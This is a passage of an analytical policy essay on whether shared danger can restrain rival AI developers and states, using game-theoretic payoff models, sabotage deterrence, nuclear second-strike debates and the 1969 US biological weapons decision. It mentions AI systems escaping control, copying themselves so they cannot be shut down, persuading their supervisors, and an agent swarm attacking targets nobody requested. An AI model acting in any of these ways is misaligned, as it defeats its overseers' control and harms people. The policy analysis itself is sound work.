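# Mutual vulnerability as a motive for restraint among rival AI developers

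## What mutual vulnerability means and who is exposed to what

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which a capability can seriously harm both rivals, whichever of them builds it. Writers on AI policy use the idea to argue for restraint without appealing to goodwill. If an AI system would endanger its maker as much as its target, each rival has a selfish reason not to build it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the strongest form of the argument. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undo another power's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it is a reason not to race. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed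 forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up, so a state racing for a decisive advantage must be counting on a sudden leap in capability, which is where the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give them so much power at home that democratic checks probably could not contain it.

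*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons on this point. Both papers deal with an extreme case. Their reasoning much less obviously applies to narrower capabilities, such as hacking or persuasion, which might be quite safe for whoever holds them.

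### Three kinds of exposure

Exposure means expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument addresses the size of the harm but does not determine the exposure. It also matters whose system does the damage. The situation is like that of two competing locksmiths in one town, either of whom could cut a master key that opens every door, including the other's.

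*Exposure to one's own system* is the expected harm to a developer, or to its state, from the capability it builds, through accident, escape, theft or rebound. A developer may accidentally lose control of a system that someone else then uses against it. Rebound is harm that occurs because the system works well, as when it eliminates demand for the developer's own products.

*Exposure to a rival's system* is the expected harm to a developer from a capability in the rival's hands. It includes harm from the rival's deliberate use of the capability and from carelessness that lets someone else use it, because the harm to the developer is the same whether or not the rival intended it.

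*Exposure to third parties* is the expected harm once the capability spreads to criminals, terrorists or smaller states. If someone copies the key and the copies reach burglars, both locksmiths' shops and every house in town are at risk. Theft can count as this kind of exposure or as exposure to one's own system. It counts as exposure to one's own system when the key was stolen from the locksmith whose exposure is being assessed, because that locksmith could have prevented the theft by never cutting the key.

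A developer acting alone can remove only its exposure to its own system. If it holds back, it is still exposed to its competitors' systems, and to outsiders who might copy a system unless every developer they could copy from also holds back. Showing that a system endangers everyone is therefore not enough to show that everyone has a reason to stop.

The same gap appears between states. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary of a longer paper of that name, says that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. A rival has reason to fear both outcomes, while the builder has reason to fear mainly the second and may think it can avoid it.

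### The rivals

The main competitors are frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models. They include Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Roussel and colleagues recount that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a road map towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies are advancing the frontier with advanced chips and a rapidly growing number of data centres, and most keep their models' design secret. China is seeking wide adoption of cheaper, open models. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and describe the American lead as a matter of national security, but they have also called for cooperation with China on safety.

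Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes exposure to a rival's AI system, and its concern is deliberate use. It argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations.

The US and Chinese governments regulate AI firms and also want what those firms make. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, written before the two presidents met in May 2026, reports that the countries still have a common interest, since each wants to stop the other from turning AI tools against it or letting rogue systems loose.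 It adds that both are testing what frontier models can do in offensive cyber operations, which makes it awkward for either to call for restraint.

Makers of open-weight models form a separate group because their decisions determine much of everyone's exposure to third parties. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Nobody can contain such a model once it is released, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains, and others can retrain it to get past its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of these models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse a release. Chinese firms dominate the current debate about these developers, but the two groups are not the same. ABC News quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America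 needs more open models of its own to counter Chinese ones.

### Why a firm and its state face different dangers

A firm bears only part of the harm it causes. Economists call the rest an externality, and for AI it could be most of the total. Suppose a firm worth 50 billion dollars releases a system that does 200 billion dollars of damage. Its owners can lose 50 billion at most. The other 150 billion falls on hospitals, banks, insurers and taxpayers. A firm that weighed only its own losses would therefore take risks that its government, counting all the damage, would refuse.

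Anthropic's chief executive wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) after a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The firm whose agents did the damage would bear very little of that loss.

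Competition widens the gap between what a firm stands to lose and what its country does. A firm that holds back can lose customers to a competitor in the same city, which costs its country nothing. The state worries about competitors abroad. A government can narrow the gap by making firms liable for damage or by requiring permission before a release, but states also let harm fall on other countries. A system that escapes from an American or Chinese data centre may do the most damage in Brazil, and neither government has to count that as its own loss.

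People within a state can fear different things. Katzke and Futerman class the concentration of power as a danger to the state that builds superintelligence. It would plainly be a danger to that state's citizens, but the officials who expected to control the superintelligence might not see it as one.

### Three capabilities

*Cyber-offence* is finding and exploiting software weaknesses to enter, spy on or disrupt other people's systems. It might harm its maker because rivals run much of the same software, so a flaw that opens a Chinese ministry's network may well open an American one. An attack also leaves traces that the victim can study and reuse. The capability might also spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a proliferation of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Those actors could pick targets in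 any country.

*Persuasion* is changing what people believe or do, by argument or by manipulation. A developer's staff regularly talk to its models, and so do the officials and voters of its home country. A sufficiently persuasive system could sway the people who are supposed to supervise it, and Roussel and colleagues list deception and manipulation among the capabilities through which humans might lose control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that mass deception and propaganda, some of it from third parties, could also make states more likely to miscalculate in a crisis. A war started by mistake would hurt both sides, regardless of who produced the propaganda.

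*Autonomous replication* is an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running without human help. This might harm the system's maker, who could no longer switch it off because shutting down one copy would leave the others running, perhaps on networks the maker depends on. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber humans.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists manipulation and cyberattacks as risks from malicious use, and loss of control as a risk from malfunction. Under this classification, the danger from manipulation and cyberattacks comes mainly from other people, while a system that escapes its operators' control endangers those operators first. It is a reasonable starting point, but a hacking agent can also malfunction, and someone could deliberately release a self-copying system.

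### What counts as restraint

Restraint means choosing not to develop, test, deploy, release or use a capability that a developer could have. These choices involve very different sacrifices and address different exposures.

Limits on development go furthest, because a developer that never builds a system cannot lose control of it or have it stolen. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that combines caps on the computing power used in training, consolidation of hardware, international verification and restrictions on research. Such limits require large sacrifices, partly because AI is dual use, with both harmful and legitimate applications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on development until it can be done safely. It concedes that the ban would give up America's technological lead, impose costs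 on industry and risk leaking secrets through verification, but argues that racing would be worse.

A limit on testing might forbid trials of a hacking agent on live networks. This removes one cause of accidents, but a developer that tests less also knows less about what it has built. Limits on release keep a model's parameters secret or confine the model to approved customers. They reduce everyone's exposure to third parties, but not to accidents inside the developer's own data centre.

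Restricting how a capability is used does not eliminate it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries, even if powerful AI enabled it to. If believed, such a promise would reduce the adversaries' exposure to deliberate attack, but it would not protect them or the United States from an AI system that escaped human control.

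Restraint also differs in whether it depends on what the rival does. In *parallel restraint*, each side holds back for its own reasons, whatever the other does. In *reciprocal restraint*, each side holds back on condition that the other does too. The two can look identical from outside, and the difference shows only when one side stops holding back, because under parallel restraint the other continues to hold back.

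Fear of its own system gives each developer a reason to hold back independently, since it can remove the danger by not building the system. Fear of a rival's system gives it a reason to bargain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that reciprocal restraint can benefit two rivals even when neither would hold back alone. If both stop, the gap between them stays fixed while their safety research continues, but if only the leader stops, the follower narrows the gap. Katzke and Futerman call this general type of situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to race.

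Industry statements include both kinds. Amodei sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among firms in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic has committed to the first whatever others do, although letting evaluators in is more a check on restraint than restraint itself. The other two steps depend on others agreeing. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared safety bars exist, which would be a temporary form of parallel restraint. The pause Anthropic described in an earlier report was fully conditional. As a commentary from Fudan University interprets it, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without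 making the world much safer.

### Deterrence and prohibition

Deterrence is easy to confuse with shared danger, partly because the term "mutual vulnerability" is used for both. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, also calls this "mutual vulnerability", meaning vulnerability to the other side's attacks. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues believe the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

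In these cases an adversary decides to inflict the harm. The shared danger from AI systems that turn on their makers doesn't depend on anyone retaliating. The test is whether the reason for restraint would remain if the rival could not hit back. It would disappear for a state that leaves its neighbour's power grid alone for fear of missiles, but remain for a state that does so because the same malicious code would spread to its own grid.

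Moral and legal motives for restraint differ from mutual vulnerability because they can stop a government from pursuing a weapon that poses no danger to it. The government may find the weapon abhorrent, or it may have signed a treaty and value its reputation. But rivals who do fear a shared danger may also put their restraint in a treaty and defend it in moral language, so a ban, such as the one on biological weapons, is weak evidence about why states accepted it.

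For shared danger to restrain rivals as its advocates hope, two conditions must hold. First, the exposure must be roughly symmetric, with each rival expecting about as much harm from the capability as the other does. A country with better-defended networks, or a firm more confident of its control over its own models, may have much less to fear. Second, symmetric exposure must change behaviour. Rivals could agree that a capability endangers them both and build it anyway, because each expects the other to, or because the people making the decision will not suffer the harm themselves.

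## Theory: when shared danger makes restraint rational

Whether a shared danger restrains anyone depends on how each rival weighs it against the cost of being left behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the comparison exact. Imagine two rivals, each deciding whether to build a dangerous capability without knowing what the other will decide. Four quantities matter to each of them:

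- *b* is the gain from having the capability alone.
- *l* is the loss from lacking it while the rival has it.
- *s* is the expected harm from one's own system.
- *r* is the expected harm from the rival's system.

Harm from third parties belongs in *s* if they would get the capability from one's own system, and in *r* if they would get it from the rival's.

If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets *b* − *s*. A side that holds back while its rival builds gets −*r* − *l*. If both build, neither has an advantage, and each gets −*s* − *r*.

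### Why fear of a rival's system does not stop a builder

If the rival holds back, building gives *b* − *s* and holding back gives 0, so building is better if *s* is less than *b*. If the rival builds, building gives −*s* − *r* and holding back gives −*r* − *l*. The *r* cancels, so building is better if *s* is less than *l*. A country can greatly fear its rival's AI system and still do better by building its own, because holding back would not remove the rival's system.

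A larger *r* makes an agreement more valuable, because if both sides stop, each moves from −*s* − *r* to 0. But it doesn't change the incentive to break the agreement, so in a single round of play only *s* can make an agreement self-enforcing.

With *b* = 4, *l* = 5 and *r* = 6, the payoffs to one side are:

| Outcome | *s* = 1 | *s* = 4.5 | *s* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
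| Only this side builds | 3 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Only the rival builds | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| Both build | −7 | −10.5 | −13 |

At *s* = 1 the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 3 by building if the other holds back, and loses 4 less by building if the other builds. Both therefore build and get −7 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back.

At *s* = 4.5, the two sides face a trust dilemma. Each does better by 0.5 if it matches the other's choice, so it should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least one half. For other values, that probability must be at least (*l* − *s*)/(*l* − *b*).

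At *s* = 7 each side should hold back whatever the other does. This is parallel restraint, and it needs no treaty.

The trust dilemma exists only while *s* lies between *b* and *l*, which here is the narrow range from 4 to 5. A larger *l* widens the range but also demands more trust. With *l* = 20 and *s* = 4.5, a side would have to be 97 per cent sure of its rival before holding back. (If *b* is larger than *l*, the middle range holds a game of chicken instead, in which each side wants to build only if the other does not.)

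*r* cancels only if building does nothing to reduce the harm from the rival's system. A state that expected its own system to disable the rival's would count *r* as a reason to build. If building gave it an even chance of preventing that harm, it would respond to a rival's building by building too whenever *s* was below 8, and the unconditional restraint at *s* = 7 would turn back into a trust dilemma. Fear of the rival also weakens the argument for restraint if the harm is total, because a state's own system adds less risk when the rival's might already kill everyone. If the rival's system has an even chance of doing so, a second system with a 10 per cent chance adds only five percentage points to the risk.

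### When the rivals are unequally exposed

If one side has *s* = 1 and the other has *s* = 4.5, the first builds whatever its rival does. The second would rather hold back if its rival did, but it can work out that its rival will build, so it builds too, and its caution does not change the outcome. They end up with −7 and −10.5, though both would have preferred that neither build.

Rivals could easily face different levels of danger from their own systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and whose safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. Such a follower should fear its own system more than the leader fears its own, but it may not act that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. The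 experiment was an abstract game, so it is only limited evidence about how governments would behave. But it suggests that the side with the most reason to be careful may also be under the most pressure to take risks.

### Playing more than once

AI rivals face this choice repeatedly, and repetition can make restraint rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sides with *s* = 1 agree to hold back, and each threatens to build in every later round if it ever catches the other building, a strategy known as a grim trigger. A side that cheats gains 3 in that round but loses 7 in every later one. Let *d* be the weight a side gives the next round relative to the present one. The later losses total 7*d*/(1 − *d*), which is enough to deter cheating if *d* is at least 0.3.

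In general, *d* must be at least (*b* − *s*)/(*b* + *r*). Here *r* matters because the rival's system is part of the punishment. Raising *r* from 0 to 26 lowers the required weight from 0.75 to 0.1.

Repeated play can also sustain restraint between the unequal pair. The side with *s* = 4.5 has no wish to cheat, and its threat to build in retaliation is credible because it would rather build than be the only one without the capability. A side with *s* = 7 is in a worse position because it would hold back even if its rival built. It therefore cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, and a bolder rival can collect 3 in every round while the *s* = 7 side suffers −11.

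The threat works only if each side notices cheating. *d* must be at least 0.55 if detection takes two rounds and at least 0.74 if it takes four. This matters for AI because a rival's work is hard to observe from outside.

Repeated play cannot sustain restraint if one round of cheating wins the contest for good, because there are no later rounds in which to punish it. Suppose a one-round head start has a chance *w* of becoming permanent, and a permanent winner goes on collecting 3 a round. The required weight on future rounds rises to 0.3/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.5 it is 0.6, and once *w* reaches 0.7, no amount of patience is enough. RAND has modelled how a temporary lead might become permanent through economic feedback that widens the gaps between leader and follower in technology quality, intensity of use and hardware capacity.

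Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version of the repeated game. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from zero to the maximum, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, follow the same pattern as the table. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are. If it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

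The boundaries depend on the speed of safety research, *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and on how fast a firm's profits rise with its own progress (*α*) and fall with its rival's (*β*). They lie at (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the moderate range runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example at 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races even though the difference is tiny.

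In this model, the risk depends only on the leading firm. A trailing firm adds nothing to the danger by racing, so its exposure to its own system is effectively zero. Even in the restrained equilibrium, it races until it catches up. The leader also keeps racing if safety research is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the existing danger continued.

Secrecy makes restraint even harder. If firms can see each other's models only after release, restraint in much of the moderate range lasts only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten this delay, which gives a strategic reason for the first of Amodei's three steps.

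The firms in this model ignore the externality, and would slow down more readily if they took some of it into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the externality as one of three obstacles to slowing down, along with impatience and the contest for the prize.

### What other models assume about exposure

The idea that fear can drive an arms race between states that want only safety is much older than AI. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less secure and arm in response, leaving the first state no safer. Robert Jervis analysed this security dilemma in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, partly by comparing it to a stag hunt. He argued that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

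Jervis's states don't have to fear that their own weapons will turn on them. They can be in a trust dilemma even when *s* is small, because they have little wish to dominate anyone and so *b* is small too. If *b* in the payoff model falls from 4 to 0.5, the trust dilemma appears even at *s* = 1, though a state must then be 89 per cent confident in its rival before it holds back.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) treats *s* as a choice. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The winner's shortcuts determine the chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything. The danger grows with the number of teams, how much they know about one another's capabilities, and their enmity, meaning how much each minds if another team wins. In this model, the teams still race even though they fully share the danger.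 If enmity is total, a team considers defeat as bad as disaster and will accept any risk to win.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result from a similar contest. A racing player sets its safety level at 0.85, where 1 means a moratorium, and gains an advantage that depends on how unpredictable the contest is. The following example assumes that two rivals are evenly matched and that 0.85 is a racing winner's chance of avoiding disaster. If the contest is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1 in their formula), racing against a rival who has paused raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Its chance of winning safely is then about 69 per cent, so racing is the better choice despite the danger. If the uncertainty is 1, racing raises the chance of winning only to 54 per cent, and the chance of winning safely falls from 50 to 46 per cent. Even a player who cares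 only about winning safely should then stay paused. Restraint becomes rational here because racing gives a smaller advantage, not because *s* has changed.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Their version of *s* includes loss of control, the concentration of power at home, and the danger that a rival attacks to stop the project. The last of these is really deterrence. If it is excluded and the likelihood of loss of control is left open, the paper does not establish that *s* is large for the officials who would hold the power.

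The argument therefore depends largely on *b* being small. The paper models states as "defensive realists", which care most about their own survival and gain little from dominating others. That is a reasonable answer to people who say that America must race in self-defence, but it won't persuade anyone who wants superintelligence for the power it would bring.

The amount of trust required is also in doubt. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a side that races alone and 0 to one that holds back alone. On these figures, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But they also describe a case in which America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. America regards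 Chinese dominance as no better than an uncontrolled superintelligence, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

They also argue that even very imperfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In the payoff model, this is true only if the difference comes from *s*. If the race is terrible because of what the rival's system might do, the required confidence does not fall.

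*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes how mutual vulnerability can lead to restraint when the leader in a technology race rewards the laggard for holding back. Both sides do research that sometimes goes wrong, and each failure harms them equally, whoever caused it. Under the bargain, the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The bargain is modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

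The bargain guarantees the leader's victory and also makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer causes failures. *r* therefore matters here because it gives the leader a reason to share. When the stakes are high, however, the bargain may work only if the gap between the sides is neither too large nor too small. In one worked example, the two sides make a deal only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to try to overtake, and a leader three ahead sees no need to share.

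A leader can secure a laggard's restraint more reliably by sharing technology than by paying cash. If the leader pays cash, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race before then. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can fail from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to rejoin the race.

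Restraint depends on how hostile the rivals are as well as on the size of the gap between them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard refrains from using the risky technology unless it catches up.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

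Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear of sabotage rather than fear of one's own system. Sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what is happening inside them.

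The payoff model can include sabotage. Suppose sabotage has a chance *m* of destroying a project before the project does any good or harm, and that a destroyed project leaves its owner with a loss of *c*. Building alone at *s* = 1 is then worth 3(1 − *m*) − *mc*. If *c* is 2, sabotage deters the builder once *m* reaches 0.6. If *c* is 0, only certain sabotage deters the builder, because the builder loses nothing by trying.

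Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who are critics of the proposal, in effect argue that *c* is close to zero, because a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would slow them down. If it pressed on regardless, it would also reveal its intentions and give its rivals grounds to escalate. And if rivals reserve their threats for the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, they could steer the state towards safer ones. These are reasons to think *c* is above zero, but they don't show that it is large.

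Other critics question whether states would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Another objection is that there is no clear line whose crossing would trigger sabotage. They reply that deterrence often works without one. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a destructive enough cyberattack, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive that is. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say that the regime lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. The reply is that it needs neither, because the aim is to disable a project in advance, which works even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

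Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that sudden advances might catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist under any policy. They are largely right, but a doctrine that normalizes sabotage could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that America will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. China might hesitate because it fears escalation, or because it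 expects to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. America might think the threats were a bluff. But a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI projects, which would make it easier for America to accept a joint slowdown. In that case sabotage would lead to reciprocal restraint, but only after a crisis between nuclear powers.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

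The case for racing, the reply from Katzke and Futerman, and the case for sabotage all assume that a lead in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. That would require defeating the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. While nuclear deterrence has lasted, states have struggled to fully impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals, according to a discussion published by 80,000 Hours. If this remains true, lacking the most advanced AI is much less dangerous, and both *l* and the chance of a permanent victory are smaller.

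James Fearon defends this view in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An attacker would need to either destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a near-perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and could not be tested in advance, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could confuse the attacker with decoys, disconnect its own command systems from outside networks and choose its tactics at random. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the rival could still smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or deliver them by underwater drone.

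Fearon uses North Korea to show what a few weapons can do. It has about 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but it is quite secure against invasion. On this view, the more serious danger from advanced AI is that it will help terrorists and other small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Fearon thinks this exposure to third parties could give America and China a common interest in limiting the spread of such capabilities.

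Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been economic. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage, but this reverses if AI cuts the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against it.

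The factor of ten is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale draws on the accounts of two launch companies, where research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of about two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, citing examples such as a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, but a few examples can't show that similar savings are possible across a whole arsenal.

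Cheap hardware might also help the defender. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that camouflage and decoy vehicles cost little, and that an attacker unsure of a submarine's position would have to use up warheads on large areas of ocean. China has about 600 warheads in total and could hardly spare that many. Lower prices also would not solve Fearon's problem that the attacker cannot rehearse. Interceptors do reduce the need for a perfect first strike, since they could shoot down the few missiles that survive it, but they could not stop a bomb already hidden in a harbour.

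Fearon therefore has the stronger case where a state has a varied arsenal and time to adapt. The danger is greater for a state that has few weapons or notices the gap too late. It could also arise even if no state can actually disarm a rival. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing their deterrent could be enough to cause a preventive attack. Pimpale likewise expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times before any of the new systems are complete.

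If Fearon is right, a state can tolerate falling behind, which makes it easier to hold back. But that view also removes one of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for thinking that *s* is large, because they infer the danger of superintelligence to its maker from its supposed power to defeat a superpower. If Pimpale is right, a state has much more to fear from falling behind, and a treaty is harder to reach. Pimpale observes that the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that would benefit only the laggard.

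## Historical cases: early bans on biological, environmental and blinding laser weapons

In November 1969 the United States gave up one of the world's most advanced arsenals of biological weapons and asked for nothing in return. A treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. States agreed in 1977 not to use the environment as a weapon, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers. These bans are promising cases for testing whether shared danger can restrain rivals, because disease, altered weather and cheap lasers could all plausibly hurt the side that introduced them.

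The bans alone are weak evidence of why states held back. In the payoff model, a state may hold back because the harm it expects from its own weapon (*s*) is large or because the gain from being the only state to have it (*b*) is close to zero, and either motive could produce the same treaty. Better evidence comes from the reasons officials recorded at the time and from what each state did when it had a chance to cheat.

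Of the three bans, only the one on blinding lasers clearly came before the weapon's use in war. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns in 1940, as Jonathan Tucker recounts in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the American germ programme. American aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina for five years before states negotiated a treaty on weather modification in war.

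### What the United States gave up in 1969

By the late 1960s the US Army had seven biological agents ready for use. Anthrax, tularaemia and botulinum toxin could kill, while brucellosis, Q fever, Venezuelan equine encephalitis and a bacterial toxin would mostly disable. The Army had also tested large-scale delivery in the mid-Pacific in 1964, when a jet sprayed bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. Tucker writes that in the largest of these tests, a cloud 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, which showed that an attack on a whole city was feasible.

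The arsenal was less impressive militarily. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes a limited inventory of agents and delivery systems, held by a country that already had a large and more reliable nuclear stockpile. Germs also decay in storage, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. That October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the findings in a top-secret paper. It describes germ weapons as highly toxic, cheap, "relatively uncontrollable" and relatively unreliable, and finds that the lethal ones have "no clearly defined military utility". They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they were a poor means of retaliation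 because a country would need time to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. Disabling agents might help against a poorly equipped enemy that could not escalate, but only if the United States was willing to use them first.

The Defense Secretary's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Nixon accepted the recommendation and extended it to toxins three months later. This was parallel restraint, since Nixon set no condition on Soviet behaviour, and Bidgood and Revill find no sign that the two governments discussed the decision beforehand.

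### Whether fear of uncontrollable spread drove the decision

In public, President Nixon gave a reason that fits the idea of shared vulnerability very well. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare had "potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics that damaged the health of future generations.

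Tucker calls this "demonstrably false". The field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions. None of the agents spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. Regis adds that a weapon delivered by bomber or missile to a distant country is unlikely to come back to harm the attacker.

The point about contagion is strong, although mosquitoes can spread Venezuelan equine encephalitis among horses and people. The point about predictability is weaker, because the President's Science Advisory Committee, which also contributed to the review, concluded that germs were slow, unreliable in the field and unpredictable in their effects. A cloud that drifts steadily over open ocean may behave differently over a city or a battlefield. Nixon was also talking about germ warfare in general, and another country might have chosen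 a contagious disease.

The secret summary is better evidence than the speech because it was not written to persuade the public. It does raise concerns about control, but the concern is that nobody could confidently confine the effects, even within a large target area. It describes this as a defect that made the weapon less useful, and does not mention the risk that an American attack could cause an epidemic in America. So uncontrollability contributed to the decision, but mainly by lowering *b*. There is little sign in the summary that it raised *s*.

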